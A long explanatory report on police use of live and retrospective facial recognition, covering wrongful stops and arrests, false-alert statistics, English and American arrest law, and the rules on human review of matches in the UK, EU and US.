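Other accounts differ slightly. *The rise of facial recognition policing*, by the journalist Mark Wilding (2026), puts the questioning at more than 20 minutes. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, whose director Silkie Carlo saw the stop and later joined Thompson's legal case, says it lasted almost 30. The group's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* also says that officers repeatedly demanded fingerprints although Thompson had shown them several identity documents. If so, the officers gave the match more weight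 than the documents. If he produced the passport photograph only near the end, the length of the stop is easier to understand. The published accounts don't make clear whether he showed it before or after the officers demanded fingerprints.

The officers had some reason to be careful. A wanted man could claim to be his own brother, and might have his brother's passport on his phone. Fingerprints would have settled the question, which may be why the officers kept asking for them. But an innocent person can have good reasons to refuse. In his witness statement, Thompson said he feared that the police would "scaremonger" innocent people into giving up personal data, which would then stay on a police database.

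The officers doubted the match but didn't let Thompson go, so he had to prove it was wrong. They don't seem to have been convinced by the software, so this is less like deference to it than like the presumption to intervene that Fussey and Murray saw in the trials, where officers who were unsure usually made the stop.

Thompson, who is Black, worries that the police often use LFR in areas with larger Black communities. He later wrote in the *Independent* that the officer who stopped him was also Black, and argued that a more representative police force doesn't by itself remove bias.

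He began legal action in May 2024. That December, the Met agreed to pay him a settlement, and the claimants dropped the part of the case about the use of LFR under the old policy on the day he was stopped. The 2026 judgment therefore covers only the policy that replaced it. This is one reason Page (2026) calls the case narrow in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. No court has ruled on how the officers treated him.

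### Do most wrong alerts end quickly?

The Met's lawyer, Anya Proops, called misidentification "a vanishingly small problem" at the High Court hearing in January 2026, Wilding reported.

The figures the judges received support this for the period since the Met tightened its settings. The alert threshold was 0.60 when officers stopped Thompson. The Met raised it to 0.64 in July 2024 and adopted its new policy that September.

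| Period | False alerts in London | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 2.1% of all alerts | Includes Thompson's stop; no breakdown for the rest |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | None out of 453 alerts | – |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 12 | No contact with four people; officers engaged with the other eight |

The Met counted ten wrong alerts in the year to September 2025. As in the other count, officers left four people alone, but they engaged with only six, each for less than five minutes. The other count seems to be higher because it includes two more wrong alerts shortly before 10 October, both of which led to an engagement.

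It seems very unlikely that these alerts led to the arrest of any of the six people in the Met's figures, because officers could hardly arrest someone, find out that they had the wrong person and release them within five minutes. The judges' figures don't include arrests, so they can't confirm that there were none in the two later cases. The claim that no wrong match led to an arrest also doesn't hold for every LFR deployment in London, because of the Soho arrest in 2018.

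Other forces may not have the same record as London either. British police scanned 8.6 million faces with LFR in 2025, according to Wilding, up from 4.7 million in 2024. The Met scanned just over three million in the year to September 2025, so other forces probably did more than half of the scanning.

A wrong stop affects someone beyond the five minutes of conversation. Thompson told the BBC that he thinks about his stop every time he passes London Bridge. His stop was much longer than the recent ones, but even in a short stop, police officers question someone in public about whether they are wanted.

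### Children

There is much less information about children. The clearest British case is still that of the 14-year-old boy whom officers stopped in Romford in 2019. In May 2025, Madeleine Stone of Big Brother Watch told the Guardian that LFR was subjecting innocent people to "lengthy, humiliating & aggressive police stops". Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition subjecting innocent people to “lengthy and aggressive” police stops* (2025) includes young Black schoolchildren among those stopped, but gives no dates, durations or outcomes. These cases may be recent, in which case the Met's figures should include them, or they may date from the trials.

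Officers can't dismiss an alert just because the person is a child. Wilding found that LFR watchlists had included hundreds of children, some as young as 12. Children are also less likely than adults to carry a passport or driving licence, so a wrong match may take longer to clear up, or officers may turn to the fingerprint scanner sooner. An annex to the Met's policy gives extra guidance on using LFR where it affects children.

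Shops have made similar mistakes. Between 2012 and 2020, facial recognition at the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and staff confronted them and sometimes threw them out. An 11-year-old girl was searched after one wrong match, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

### When an identity document doesn't help

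The longest detentions have come from retrospective searches. Investigators using these searches have time to look for other evidence before they act, because nobody is about to walk out of sight, but in several cases they still arrested the wrong person.

In January 2026, two Hampshire Constabulary officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer, at his home in Southampton. He was suspected of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town more than 100 miles away that he says he had never visited. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that he offered the officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but they handcuffed him and took him into custody.

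Choudhury then waited ten hours in a cell for officers from Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary. Wilding reports that when they showed him a picture of the suspect, he asked whether it looked anything like him, and they laughed at how little it did. They released him at about two in the morning. He found out only a week later, after he had complained, that facial recognition had picked him out.

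Thames Valley Police told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied racial profiling, saying that officers had compared the pictures themselves before the arrest. If so, somebody checked the match and got it wrong. The officers who came to his door could have looked into his alibi, but they were acting for another force. The people who could see that he didn't resemble the suspect met him only at the end of the day.

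Choudhury's case also shows why a wrong retrospective match can be harder to disprove than a wrong LFR alert. Thompson could clear himself by proving that he was Shaun Thompson, because the police wanted someone else. The officers who came for Choudhury already had his name and address but wrongly believed he was the man in the picture, so a passport would only have confirmed that they had found the person they came to arrest. He needed someone to check where he had been, or to compare his face with the picture again.

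In another case, South Wales Police wrongly arrested a Black man who had appeared 32nd in a list of possible matches for a stalking suspect. Wilding reported that the force paid him damages in November 2025 and apologised for unacceptable service. Someone must have thought him worth pursuing even though the software rated 31 other faces as more similar to the suspect's, so the arrest doesn't look like simple deference to the software's ranking.

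American police have kept people in custody for much longer. Facial recognition matched Christopher Gatlin to the suspect in an assault he did not commit, and he spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name. The Federation of American Scientists reported that, by March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition matches, and most of the people arrested were Black.

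### What the police inspectorate found

In November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported on how forces use retrospective searches. The government had asked for the inspection after tests found bias in the search software. According to a government summary of *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID*, the police were then "confident" that their training and working practices protected the public from this bias.

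The inspectors found gaps in those practices. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. They didn't realise that a match is only a lead and that they had to make further enquiries before acting against anyone. Others knew this but didn't always check enough. In what the inspectors called a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

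Some mistakes began earlier, when users searched with blurred images or images that contained several faces. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

Even a small proportion of mistakes could affect many people, because police make many searches. They ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspection figures cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. In about 216,000 searches, then, someone had to decide whether any of the faces was the right one. The figures don't include how often those decisions were wrong, or how many innocent people police then questioned or arrested.

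Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said people could become suspects without ever learning why, because the police don't always log their searches. Choudhury found out the reason only because he complained. Two solicitors told Wilding they were working on other claims of wrongful arrest, but someone who doesn't know that facial recognition was involved is unlikely to bring one.

The findings also weaken police forces' argument that lower match thresholds carry little risk because people make the final decision on any arrest. That decision offers much less protection if the person making it thinks the match is already evidence. Tests have repeatedly shown that lower thresholds produce more wrong matches for women and people of colour. Wilding found that forces knew this but still lobbied to keep a lower setting so that their searches would stay broad.

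The College of Policing describes a force whose staff check thoroughly, comparing possible matches with intelligence systems and other data before confirming anyone's identity. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said the police remained committed to using it responsibly. Fussey pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, yet the report describes investigators who took the computer's suggestions at face value.

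The inspection didn't cover live facial recognition, so it can't show whether officers using it make the same mistake. Their rules are clear that an alert is not enough for an arrest, and they meet the person before deciding what to do next. But in Thompson's case, officers who knew enough to doubt the match still threatened to arrest him.

A wrongful arrest can also make another one more likely. The police had Choudhury's picture because officers in Portsmouth arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the photograph. A judge had ruled in 2012 that the police were unlawfully keeping pictures of people in that position, but the inspectors still found custody images that forces should have deleted. The police photographed Choudhury again after his arrest in January, and he is afraid the new picture will lead to more false matches.

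## Does an alert give an officer legal grounds to stop someone?

The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson were acting on an alert they doubted. Whether it gave them any power over him depends on what they wanted to do, because English law has separate rules for questioning, searching and arresting people. An alert can help justify an arrest, but only if the person on the watchlist is someone the police could lawfully arrest. It doesn't entitle an officer to hold a passer-by just to find out who they are.

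Surrey and Sussex Police, in *Live Facial Recognition (LFR) Technology* (2025), say the legal power to run the cameras comes from the common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case, and note that the High Court called this power "amply sufficient" in 2019. But that ruling was about scanning faces and compiling watchlists, and it gave officers no new powers over the people the software picks out.

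### Questioning, searching and arresting

In England and Wales, most of the relevant powers come from the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE).

| Encounter | What the officer needs | Must the person stay? | Must the person give a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | No special power | No | No, with a few exceptions |
| Stop and search under PACE | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the person is carrying stolen goods, a weapon or another prohibited item | Yes, until the search is over | No |
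| Arrest on suspicion | Reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an offence and to believe that an arrest is necessary | Yes | No, but refusing can make an arrest necessary |
| Arrest on a warrant | A valid warrant for that person | Yes | No |

An officer can question anyone, but the person can usually refuse to answer and walk away. In *Rice v Connolly* (1966), the High Court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to give police his full name and address, because people have a moral duty to help the police but not a legal one. One exception is that people must give their name and address if an officer believes they have behaved antisocially. The campaign group Liberty, in *Police use of facial recognition technology*, suggests that people ask whether the officer is detaining them and leave if the answer is no.

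Giving an officer false details is riskier than staying silent. In one example in *Police use of facial recognition*, officers arrested a suspected shoplifter for obstructing the police as well as for theft after he tried to give false details. The right to withhold a name also gives less protection where officers have a facial recognition app on their phones, which the guide describes as a way to identify people who are "unable or unwilling" to give their name.

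An officer who is only asking questions can't physically hold someone. In *Wood v DPP* (2008), police were looking for a man called Fraser after an incident in a pub. An officer took hold of another man who fitted the description, to check whether he was Fraser. The High Court ruled this unlawful because the officer was not arresting him.

This is a problem for LFR because an officer responding to an alert, like that officer, wants to establish who someone is. English police have no general power to detain a person briefly to do this. They can ask, or they can arrest the person if they have grounds. The police term "engagement" covers both, so a person who has just triggered an alert may not realise that they are free to go.

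**Stop and search.** A PACE search requires suspicion about what someone is carrying, and a face match provides no information about that. Under Code A, the official rules for these searches, officers can't use a person's previous convictions as grounds or detain someone in the hope of finding grounds. Fussey and colleagues point out that recognising a person can help justify a search, but the officer would also need a reason to think they have a prohibited item now. A ten-year-old custody photograph wouldn't provide that reason, but recent intelligence that a wanted man carries a knife might.

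Officers can sometimes search people without individual suspicion, for example where a senior officer has authorised searches in an area under section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. Liberty warns that police may use such powers alongside LFR. An alert could then determine whom officers search without their ever having to defend it as a ground for suspicion. *Suspicion by design* (Dixon, 2025) argues that facial recognition is already becoming a "de facto ground for police action". But Dixon, a volunteer for the campaign group StopWatch, gives no examples of searches that followed an alert.

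**Arrest on suspicion.** Section 24 of PACE requires an officer to have reasonable grounds both for suspecting the person and for believing that an arrest is necessary. One accepted reason is that the officer can't otherwise find out the suspect's name. British Transport Police remind officers that refusing to give a name is not a crime in itself and doesn't automatically justify an arrest. A refusal can make an arrest necessary only if the officer already has other reasonable grounds to suspect the person.

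A similar rule applies to the mobile fingerprint scanner. Under section 61 of PACE, officers can take fingerprints in the street without consent if they reasonably suspect the person of an offence and either don't know the person's name or have reason to doubt it. If they have no such suspicion, the person can refuse.

**Arrest on a warrant.** A court has already authorised the arrest, so the officer doesn't need to assess the evidence for the offence. But the warrant covers only the person it names, and the courts have applied this strictly. In *Hoye v Bush* (1840), a constable arrested Richard Hoye, the man the authorities wanted, but the warrant named John Hoye, so the arrest was unlawful. An officer who arrests a look-alike may therefore have less legal protection under a warrant than under section 24, which allows for honest and reasonable mistakes.

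### How much suspicion is enough?

Reasonable suspicion is a low standard. In *Hussien v Chong Fook Kam* (1969), Lord Devlin summed up suspicion as "I suspect but I cannot prove". Police normally arrest people at an early stage of an investigation, so they don't need enough evidence to convict, or even to charge.

The leading case is *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996). A constable had arrested a man after a superior officer said at a briefing that the man was involved in a murder. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the arrest and set out a two-part test. The arresting officer has to genuinely suspect the person, and the information in that officer's mind has to be enough for a reasonable observer to suspect them too. This information can come from somebody else and can turn out to be wrong.

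The judges also held, however, that a constable can't arrest someone simply because a superior has ordered it. The constable needs to know something that points to the person's guilt. An officer may therefore have grounds to arrest a man in a black coat after hearing over the radio that he matches a named robbery suspect, but not after hearing only "stop the man in the black coat". This is a good reason for the Home Office's rule that the officer who approaches the person must make a separate decision about the alert.

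The officer's suspicion must also be genuine. An officer can suspect someone and still have doubts, but one who has decided that the alert probably picked out the wrong person will struggle to meet this requirement. If the doubts grow during the stop, the officer can lose the power to hold the person.

### Who is on the list, and why?

An alert can support an arrest only if the passer-by appears to be the person on the watchlist and the officer has a power to arrest that person. Better software helps only with the first condition, so even a perfect match gives police no power to detain someone they could not otherwise detain.

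An alert is most useful when the person on the watchlist is a wanted suspect. If the watchlist entry records that detectives suspect the person of a particular robbery, and the officer thinks the faces match, the officer has information about both identity and guilt. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes only this kind of case. It requires the officer to have reasonable grounds for thinking the person is responsible for an offence, and a justification for arresting them.

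But the officer is relying on the watchlist entry, which can be out of date, as one was in Romford. Senior officers told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that they chose watchlist images by general crime category and didn't assess the threat each person posed, Computer Weekly reported. During the planning of one London trial, some officers wanted to include everyone "wanted" in London, more than 23,700 people, according to Fussey and colleagues. A longer list makes it less likely that anyone has recently checked whether each person on it is still wanted.

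South Wales Police partly addressed this problem during its trials by colour-coding alerts, with pink for people wanted on a warrant and amber for suspects. Officers could then see which kind of legal power might apply before they approached anyone.

Someone under a court order isn't committing an offence by walking down the street. British Transport Police therefore tell officers to rely on their common-law power to ask questions when they only want to check whether the person is complying. The person can decline to answer, even if the match is certain.

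Where an alert happens can affect whether an officer has grounds to stop someone. In one of the force's examples, a football fan under an order not to travel to away matches abroad triggers an alert before a match at St Pancras International, the London station for trains to Europe. Being there doesn't prove that the fan is about to board a train, but together with the order and the fixture list, it could give an officer reasonable suspicion. The same alert in a supermarket wouldn't suggest anything illegal.

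Being missing isn't an offence, and a missing adult may have chosen not to be found. An officer who finds a missing adult can ask whether they are safe but needs another power to keep them there. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, for example, police can detain someone who appears to have a mental disorder and to need immediate care or control. For a child, the Children Act 1989 lets police step in if they have reasonable cause to believe the child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm.

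The government guide gives the example of a 15-year-old whom police believed to be missing. He refused to tell officers who he was, so they identified him with a phone app and took him to safety. The legal basis for taking him away would have been the danger he was in, not the match, which only established his name. British Transport Police left missing people off their watchlists when they began their live facial recognition pilot in February 2026.

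### Is a checked alert enough for an arrest?

There is broad agreement that officers should not arrest everyone who triggers an alert. It is harder to decide whether they should make an arrest when an alert for a wanted suspect has a high score and the officer judges that the person's face matches the picture.

There is a good argument that an alert is enough. The courts accept suspicion based on a colleague's briefing or an informant's tip, and either can be much less reliable than recent LFR alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Met made 962 arrests after LFR deployments in the year when it counted ten false alerts. An officer who recognises a wanted man from memory can arrest him. Good software is better than most people at matching strangers' faces, so it would be odd if an alert gave an officer less power than memory does.

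In *Castorina v Chief Constable of Surrey* (1988), detectives investigating a burglary that looked like an inside job arrested a former employee who was said to have a grudge. The Court of Appeal held that they had reasonable grounds, even though they could have made more enquiries first. By that reasoning, an officer who arrests someone without first asking for a passport may still have reasonable suspicion.

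Yeung and Li (2025), in *From wild west to responsible AI testing in the wild*, argue instead that an alert can't amount to reasonable suspicion by itself, because it is only an estimate and may be wrong. Officers may still approach the person and ask questions, but they must remember that the person is free to refuse. Yeung and Li also argue that the choice of threshold affects whether police use of live facial recognition is lawful, since a lower threshold exposes more innocent people to these encounters.

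English law allows officers to act on information that proves wrong, so the possibility of error doesn't by itself rule out a stop based on an alert. A better reason for caution is that the software gives the officer a score but no reasons, whereas an informant can explain how they know something. The officer is supposed to make up for this by comparing the faces, but people find it hard to tell look-alikes apart and may be more willing to accept a match that the software has suggested.

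Police guidance is closer to Yeung and Li's position, since both the Met and British Transport Police tell officers not to rely on an alert alone. Both make an exception for people who refuse to cooperate, but officers still need a legal power in those cases, because a police force can't create new powers through policy.

The guidance may be stricter than the law. A court could find that an officer who arrested a suspect on a convincing match had reasonable suspicion, even if the arrest broke their police force's policy. The guidance is still sensible, because a short conversation will often show whether the match is right. The guidance also makes it harder for an officer to claim that an immediate arrest was necessary.

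### The same alert at 2% and 60%

Suppose an alert matches a passer-by to a man whom detectives suspect of robbery. In one version of this case, 2% of the system's alerts are wrong, which was about the Met's rate in the months around Thompson's stop. In the other, 60% are wrong, which is close to the proportion of identity checks that were mistaken in the London trials.

An officer then compares the man with the picture. If officers are as accurate as the Sydney passport staff who compared people in person with photographs, they will reject 6% of the correct matches and accept 14% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 alerts, the results would be as follows.

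| | 2% of alerts wrong | 60% of alerts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts | 980 | 400 |
| Wrong alerts | 20 | 600 |
| Right alerts that officers accept | 921 | 376 |
| Wrong alerts that officers accept | 3 | 84 |
| Chance that an accepted alert is wrong | 0.3% | 18% |

At 2%, it is hard to argue that the officer lacks reasonable suspicion about the man's identity. Few witness descriptions could be as reliable. If the man later sued for wrongful arrest, the dispute would probably be over whether the watchlist entry was sound and whether the officer needed to arrest him before asking who he was.

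When the error rate is 60%, the officer's check makes much more difference. Before the check, the man is probably not the suspect. That might not rule out reasonable suspicion, because the courts have never set a percentage and a 40% chance of having found a robbery suspect is substantial. But an officer who knew the error rate would find it difficult to explain why an arrest was necessary before a simple check. A careful comparison lowers the chance of a mistake to 18%, which makes the case for reasonable suspicion much stronger.

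The officers in this example judge alerts more accurately than those in the London trials, where most of the alerts that officers accepted and then checked were wrong. A force therefore can't assume that a weak alert becomes strong because someone has looked at it.

An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate among low-scoring alerts. Suppose that 15 of the 20 wrong alerts in the 2% version were among the 100 with the lowest scores. An alert in that group would have a 15% chance of being wrong, compared with about 0.6% for any other alert. An officer who knew only the overall rate would greatly underestimate the chance that an alert just above the threshold was wrong.

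Because the test in *O'Hara* depends on the information in the officer's mind, a force that exaggerates the software's accuracy could make it easier for an officer to defend a wrongful arrest. For example, an officer who took the "100% effective" claim at the Stratford briefing to mean that alerts were never wrong would have had a stronger suspicion than the facts justified. A court could decide that the belief was unreasonable, but the arrested person would have to find out what the officers had heard.

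### Stops and arrests in the United States

American police, unlike English officers, can briefly detain someone if they have reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that the person is involved in a crime (*Terry v Ohio*, 1968). An arrest requires probable cause, which is a higher standard. The Supreme Court hasn't defined either standard as a percentage probability. Some states also require people to give their name during a Terry stop, and the Court upheld such a law in *Hiibel v Sixth Judicial District Court of Nevada* (2004).

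In *United States v Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed police to stop a man because another town's force had issued a flyer saying he was wanted for questioning about a robbery. The stop was lawful only because the force that issued the flyer had reasonable suspicion. By the same logic, an American officer could probably rely on a watchlist entry if the people who wrote it had good grounds, but would still need good reason to think that the person they stopped was the one listed.

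American law also tolerates reasonable mistakes about identity. In *Hill v California* (1971), police went to arrest a robbery suspect called Hill and found another man, Miller, in Hill's apartment. Miller fitted Hill's description, and the officers arrested him even though he showed them identification in his own name. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest. But the officers had found Miller in the suspect's home, which is much better supporting evidence than a face in a busy street.

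The closest comparison with an LFR alert is an alert from a number-plate camera. In 2009, a police camera in San Francisco misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate and reported it as stolen. The stolen plate belonged to a truck, and Green was driving a Lexus. The officers in the camera car couldn't see the plate clearly but radioed the alert to colleagues. A sergeant stopped Green without checking the plate, and officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her.

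In *Green v City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court treated the unchecked alert as not enough on its own to justify a stop. It sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the sergeant could reasonably have assumed that the officers in the camera car had confirmed the plate. LFR officers who act on a colleague's radio message could face the same question.

The comparison with number plates supports a duty to check, but faces are harder to check because an officer can study two of them carefully and still make a mistake. A wrong digit is visible to anyone close enough to read the plate. A court that followed *Green* would have to decide whether an officer's opinion that two faces match counts as confirmation in the same sense as reading a plate.

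Many American police forces treat a facial recognition match as an "investigative lead only". New York's police department, for example, doesn't accept a possible match as probable cause. These policies mostly concern retrospective searches. Several forces have still arrested people after gathering very little evidence beyond the match.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after software matched his old driving licence photograph to a still from a shop's security camera and a security contractor picked him out of a set of photographs. The contractor had watched the footage but had not seen the theft in person. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

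Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to change its rules. Its police can no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. The line-up rule matters because the software picks people who look like the suspect, so a witness may choose the same wrong person for the same reason. Detectives now need independent evidence connecting the suspect with the crime. An officer acting on an LFR alert in the street is unlikely to have any, apart from what the person says or shows them.

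### What no court has decided

As of December 2026, no English court appears to have ruled on whether an LFR alert can amount to reasonable suspicion, with or without an officer's check. The judgment in Thompson's case didn't cover this question because it dealt only with the Met's general policy, as Tech Policy Press explained in *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute*. An appeal on the same grounds wouldn't raise it either.

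Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues ask who will check that officers really have reasonable suspicion when a match is part of their decision. A court can check this only if someone brings a claim, and a person who walks away after a five-minute conversation has little reason to bring one. A claim can also be settled before a judge examines the stop, as Thompson's was.

If a suitable case reaches court, the judges may have to decide when an "engagement" becomes a detention. An officer may believe the person is free to leave, while the person sees several officers blocking the way and assumes otherwise. The court might also have to decide whether the police must disclose the similarity score and the system's error rate. An arrested person can't easily challenge the officer's grounds without these figures.

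American courts don't appear to have settled whether a live face match can justify a Terry stop. *Green* was about number plates, and it is binding only in the western states that the appeals court covers. The Detroit agreement binds only that city's police.

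## When must a human check a match before police act?

Nearly all rules on police facial recognition require some human involvement before officers act on a match. Under some rules, any human decision is enough. Others require "meaningful" involvement, a trained reviewer, or separate confirmation by two people.

The European Union has the toughest rule, but it doesn't apply yet and lets governments exempt the police. Some American cities already have strict rules, but these can fail in practice. In New Orleans, alerts reached officers without going through the reviewers, and in New York, a police unit often skipped a review that the force's own policy requires.

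### Any person, or a meaningful one?

Section 49 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 stopped police from taking a "significant decision" about someone "based solely on automated processing", unless the law required or authorised it. A decision was significant if it had an adverse legal effect on the person or otherwise significantly affected them.

This did little to control facial recognition, because the section didn't specify how much a person had to contribute to a decision. An officer who glanced at an alert and then arrested someone had still made a decision. A lawful arrest on suspicion could never be fully automated anyway, since the arresting officer must genuinely suspect the person.

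The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced section 49 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act relaxed the ban for many kinds of data but kept it for sensitive data, which includes the biometric data that police use to identify people.

Approving an automated decision without examining it should therefore no longer be enough, but the Act doesn't specify what kind of review is. It requires police to consider how far a decision relied on profiling (the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour), and ministers can add detail through regulations. European data protection authorities addressed the same problem in their 2018 guidance on automated decisions, which called for a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

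The Met's engagement officers clearly have the authority, because they can reject an alert. Their competence is less certain, because forces may not test it. An officer who carefully compares both pictures and honestly but wrongly concludes that they match has probably still been meaningfully involved, because the legal test is how the officer reached the decision.

The law may not require a human to check a match before an officer approaches someone. If the officer only asks a few questions and the person is free to leave, the police could argue that the decision to approach them isn't significant. An arrest is clearly a significant decision, and a stop like Shaun Thompson's falls somewhere in between, because officers demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him.

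Police policy is stricter than the Act, since the Met requires a trained reviewer and port immigration checks require two. These policies have some legal force because public bodies must normally follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to. But a force can rewrite its own policy, as the Met did in 2024.

A dedicated law could turn these policies into duties. The Home Office closed a consultation on reforming police use of biometrics in February 2026, and the legal blog Inforrm expects the *Thompson* judgment to influence what follows. Until Parliament passes such a law, British police forces will continue to set most of the detailed rules on checking alerts.

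### Can a human check make up for biased software?

The Court of Appeal considered this question in 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. It criticised the force for leaving officers too much discretion and found that the force had broken the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. Panopticon's *AI and Policing* explains that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

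A year earlier, the High Court had found no breach of the equality duty, partly because an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal didn't think this was enough. The duty is about process, so the force had to investigate the software whether or not officers later caught its mistakes. The judges added that people make mistakes too, especially when they identify strangers, which is why criminal courts warn juries about identification evidence.

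The experiments on face matching support the judges' second point. There is also a mathematical reason why checking can't remove bias. Suppose the software produces 20 wrong alerts for one group and 10 for another group of the same size. If reviewers accept 14% of wrong matches, as the Sydney passport staff did with living people, about three people from the first group and one or two from the second will be wrongly stopped. Checking spares most of the 30 people, but someone in the first group is still twice as likely to be stopped by mistake. If the software also finds closer look-alikes for the first group, reviewers will catch a smaller share of that group's wrong alerts and the gap will widen.

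The court objected that the force had never found out whether the software was biased, though it did not find that it was. A police force therefore can't answer a complaint about bias just by saying that an officer makes the final decision.

According to Holgate and Farbey, the Court of Appeal considered it "crucial" that the system almost instantly deleted the data of people who didn't match, before anyone could look at it. The court also described the effect on Ed Bridges, the man who brought the case, as negligible. But he was not on the watchlist and the police had not stopped him, so the court was not assessing the effect of a mistaken stop.

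### What *Thompson* left open

The High Court's April 2026 judgment in Thompson's case didn't fill that gap because it didn't cover his stop. The judges stressed that they were not deciding whether live facial recognition is a good idea, and the claimants didn't ask them to decide whether its use was proportionate.

The judges had to decide whether the Met's new policy limited officers' discretion enough. They concluded that its scope did not depend "on the will of those who apply it, rather than on the law itself". The policy sets out when and where the Met can use the cameras and who can go on a watchlist. It also requires a senior officer to decide that each deployment is proportionate.

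Both sides accepted the judges' description of how engagement officers decide whether a match is "viable" and argued about other parts of the policy. The ruling is therefore weak support for the claim that the courts have approved how the Met checks alerts.

Someone could still challenge the checks in court. In *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a power to stop and search people without suspicion. One problem was that the guidance covered how to carry out a search but gave no criteria for choosing whom to stop. A claimant could argue that the word "viable" leaves officers similarly free to decide which alerts to act on.

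But this argument would be weaker than the one in *Gillan*, because national guidance lists factors to consider when judging an alert, and an officer still needs an ordinary legal power to search or arrest anyone. The claimant would have a better chance if officers used alerts to choose people for searches that don't require individual suspicion.

The next case is more likely to be about discrimination. Inforrm notes that the claimants in *Thompson* said little about the equality duty, and the judges found their discrimination arguments undeveloped and unsupported by evidence. Panopticon, a blog by barristers from the chambers that represented the Met, expects discrimination to be "fertile ground" for later claims. The judges declined to speculate about whether the policy could cover permanent cameras. If the planned appeal kept to the same grounds, it would again be about watchlists and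 locations.

### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition and sets a stricter rule for acting on any match. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a serious crime. A court or an independent authority normally has to approve the use in advance. Even when the use is allowed, police can't take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on" the system's output.

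These rules have applied since February 2025. Like the old British law, the bar on solely automated decisions doesn't specify how much a person has to contribute.

Article 14(5) prohibits any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The arrangement in Romford would break this rule, because a street officer could stop someone the control room had decided to leave alone.

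According to the Act's introduction, one of the two people can be the person operating the system, so the pair could be an operator in a van and an officer on the street. Each would have to verify the match, which an officer who had only heard a description over the radio couldn't do.

Police may never have to follow the two-person rule. If EU or national lawmakers consider separate verification disproportionate, they can exempt law enforcement, border control, migration and asylum authorities. A company running a similar system can't use this exemption, even though a police mistake could lead to an arrest.

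A practical reason for an exemption is that a suspect may disappear during a second review. That doesn't settle whether the second review prevents enough mistakes to justify the delay. But the exemption doesn't require a government to replace the review with another safeguard.

The rule also isn't in force yet. It is one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay also covers the Act's special rules on retrospective searches. In the meantime, a 2016 EU directive bars police from making seriously harmful decisions by automated means alone, unless a law with safeguards allows it.

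The Act also says, unusually for a law, that the people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since wrong labels misled the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study even after a warning.

### American rules on human review

No US federal law sets a general standard for reviewing police face matches. Department of Justice guidance recommends that police treat a match only as an investigative lead, which many forces' own policies already require. The guidance does not bind state and local forces, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that led to it.

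Seven federal agencies used facial recognition services between October 2019 and March 2022, and all seven started without requiring staff to be trained in the technology. The congressional watchdog GAO (2023) found that six of them ran about 60,000 searches without a training requirement. Someone may have reviewed every result of those searches, but that person did not have to know how the system worked or how it could go wrong. By April 2023, two of the seven agencies had begun to require training.

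Some states go further. A 2020 Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" when public agencies use facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects. Unlike the British Act, it defines the term, as review by one or more people who have training and the authority to change the decision. The training must cover what the software can and can't do and how to interpret its results.

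The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has a more elaborate procedure. It doesn't use live facial recognition, so its reviewers have more time than an officer responding to an alert. Under its policy, updated in *Facial Recognition* (2026), a trained investigator compares each candidate with the picture of the unknown person, looking at features such as the ears, hairline and scars. Other facial recognition investigators then review the proposed match, and a supervisor must approve it before it goes to the detective on the case.

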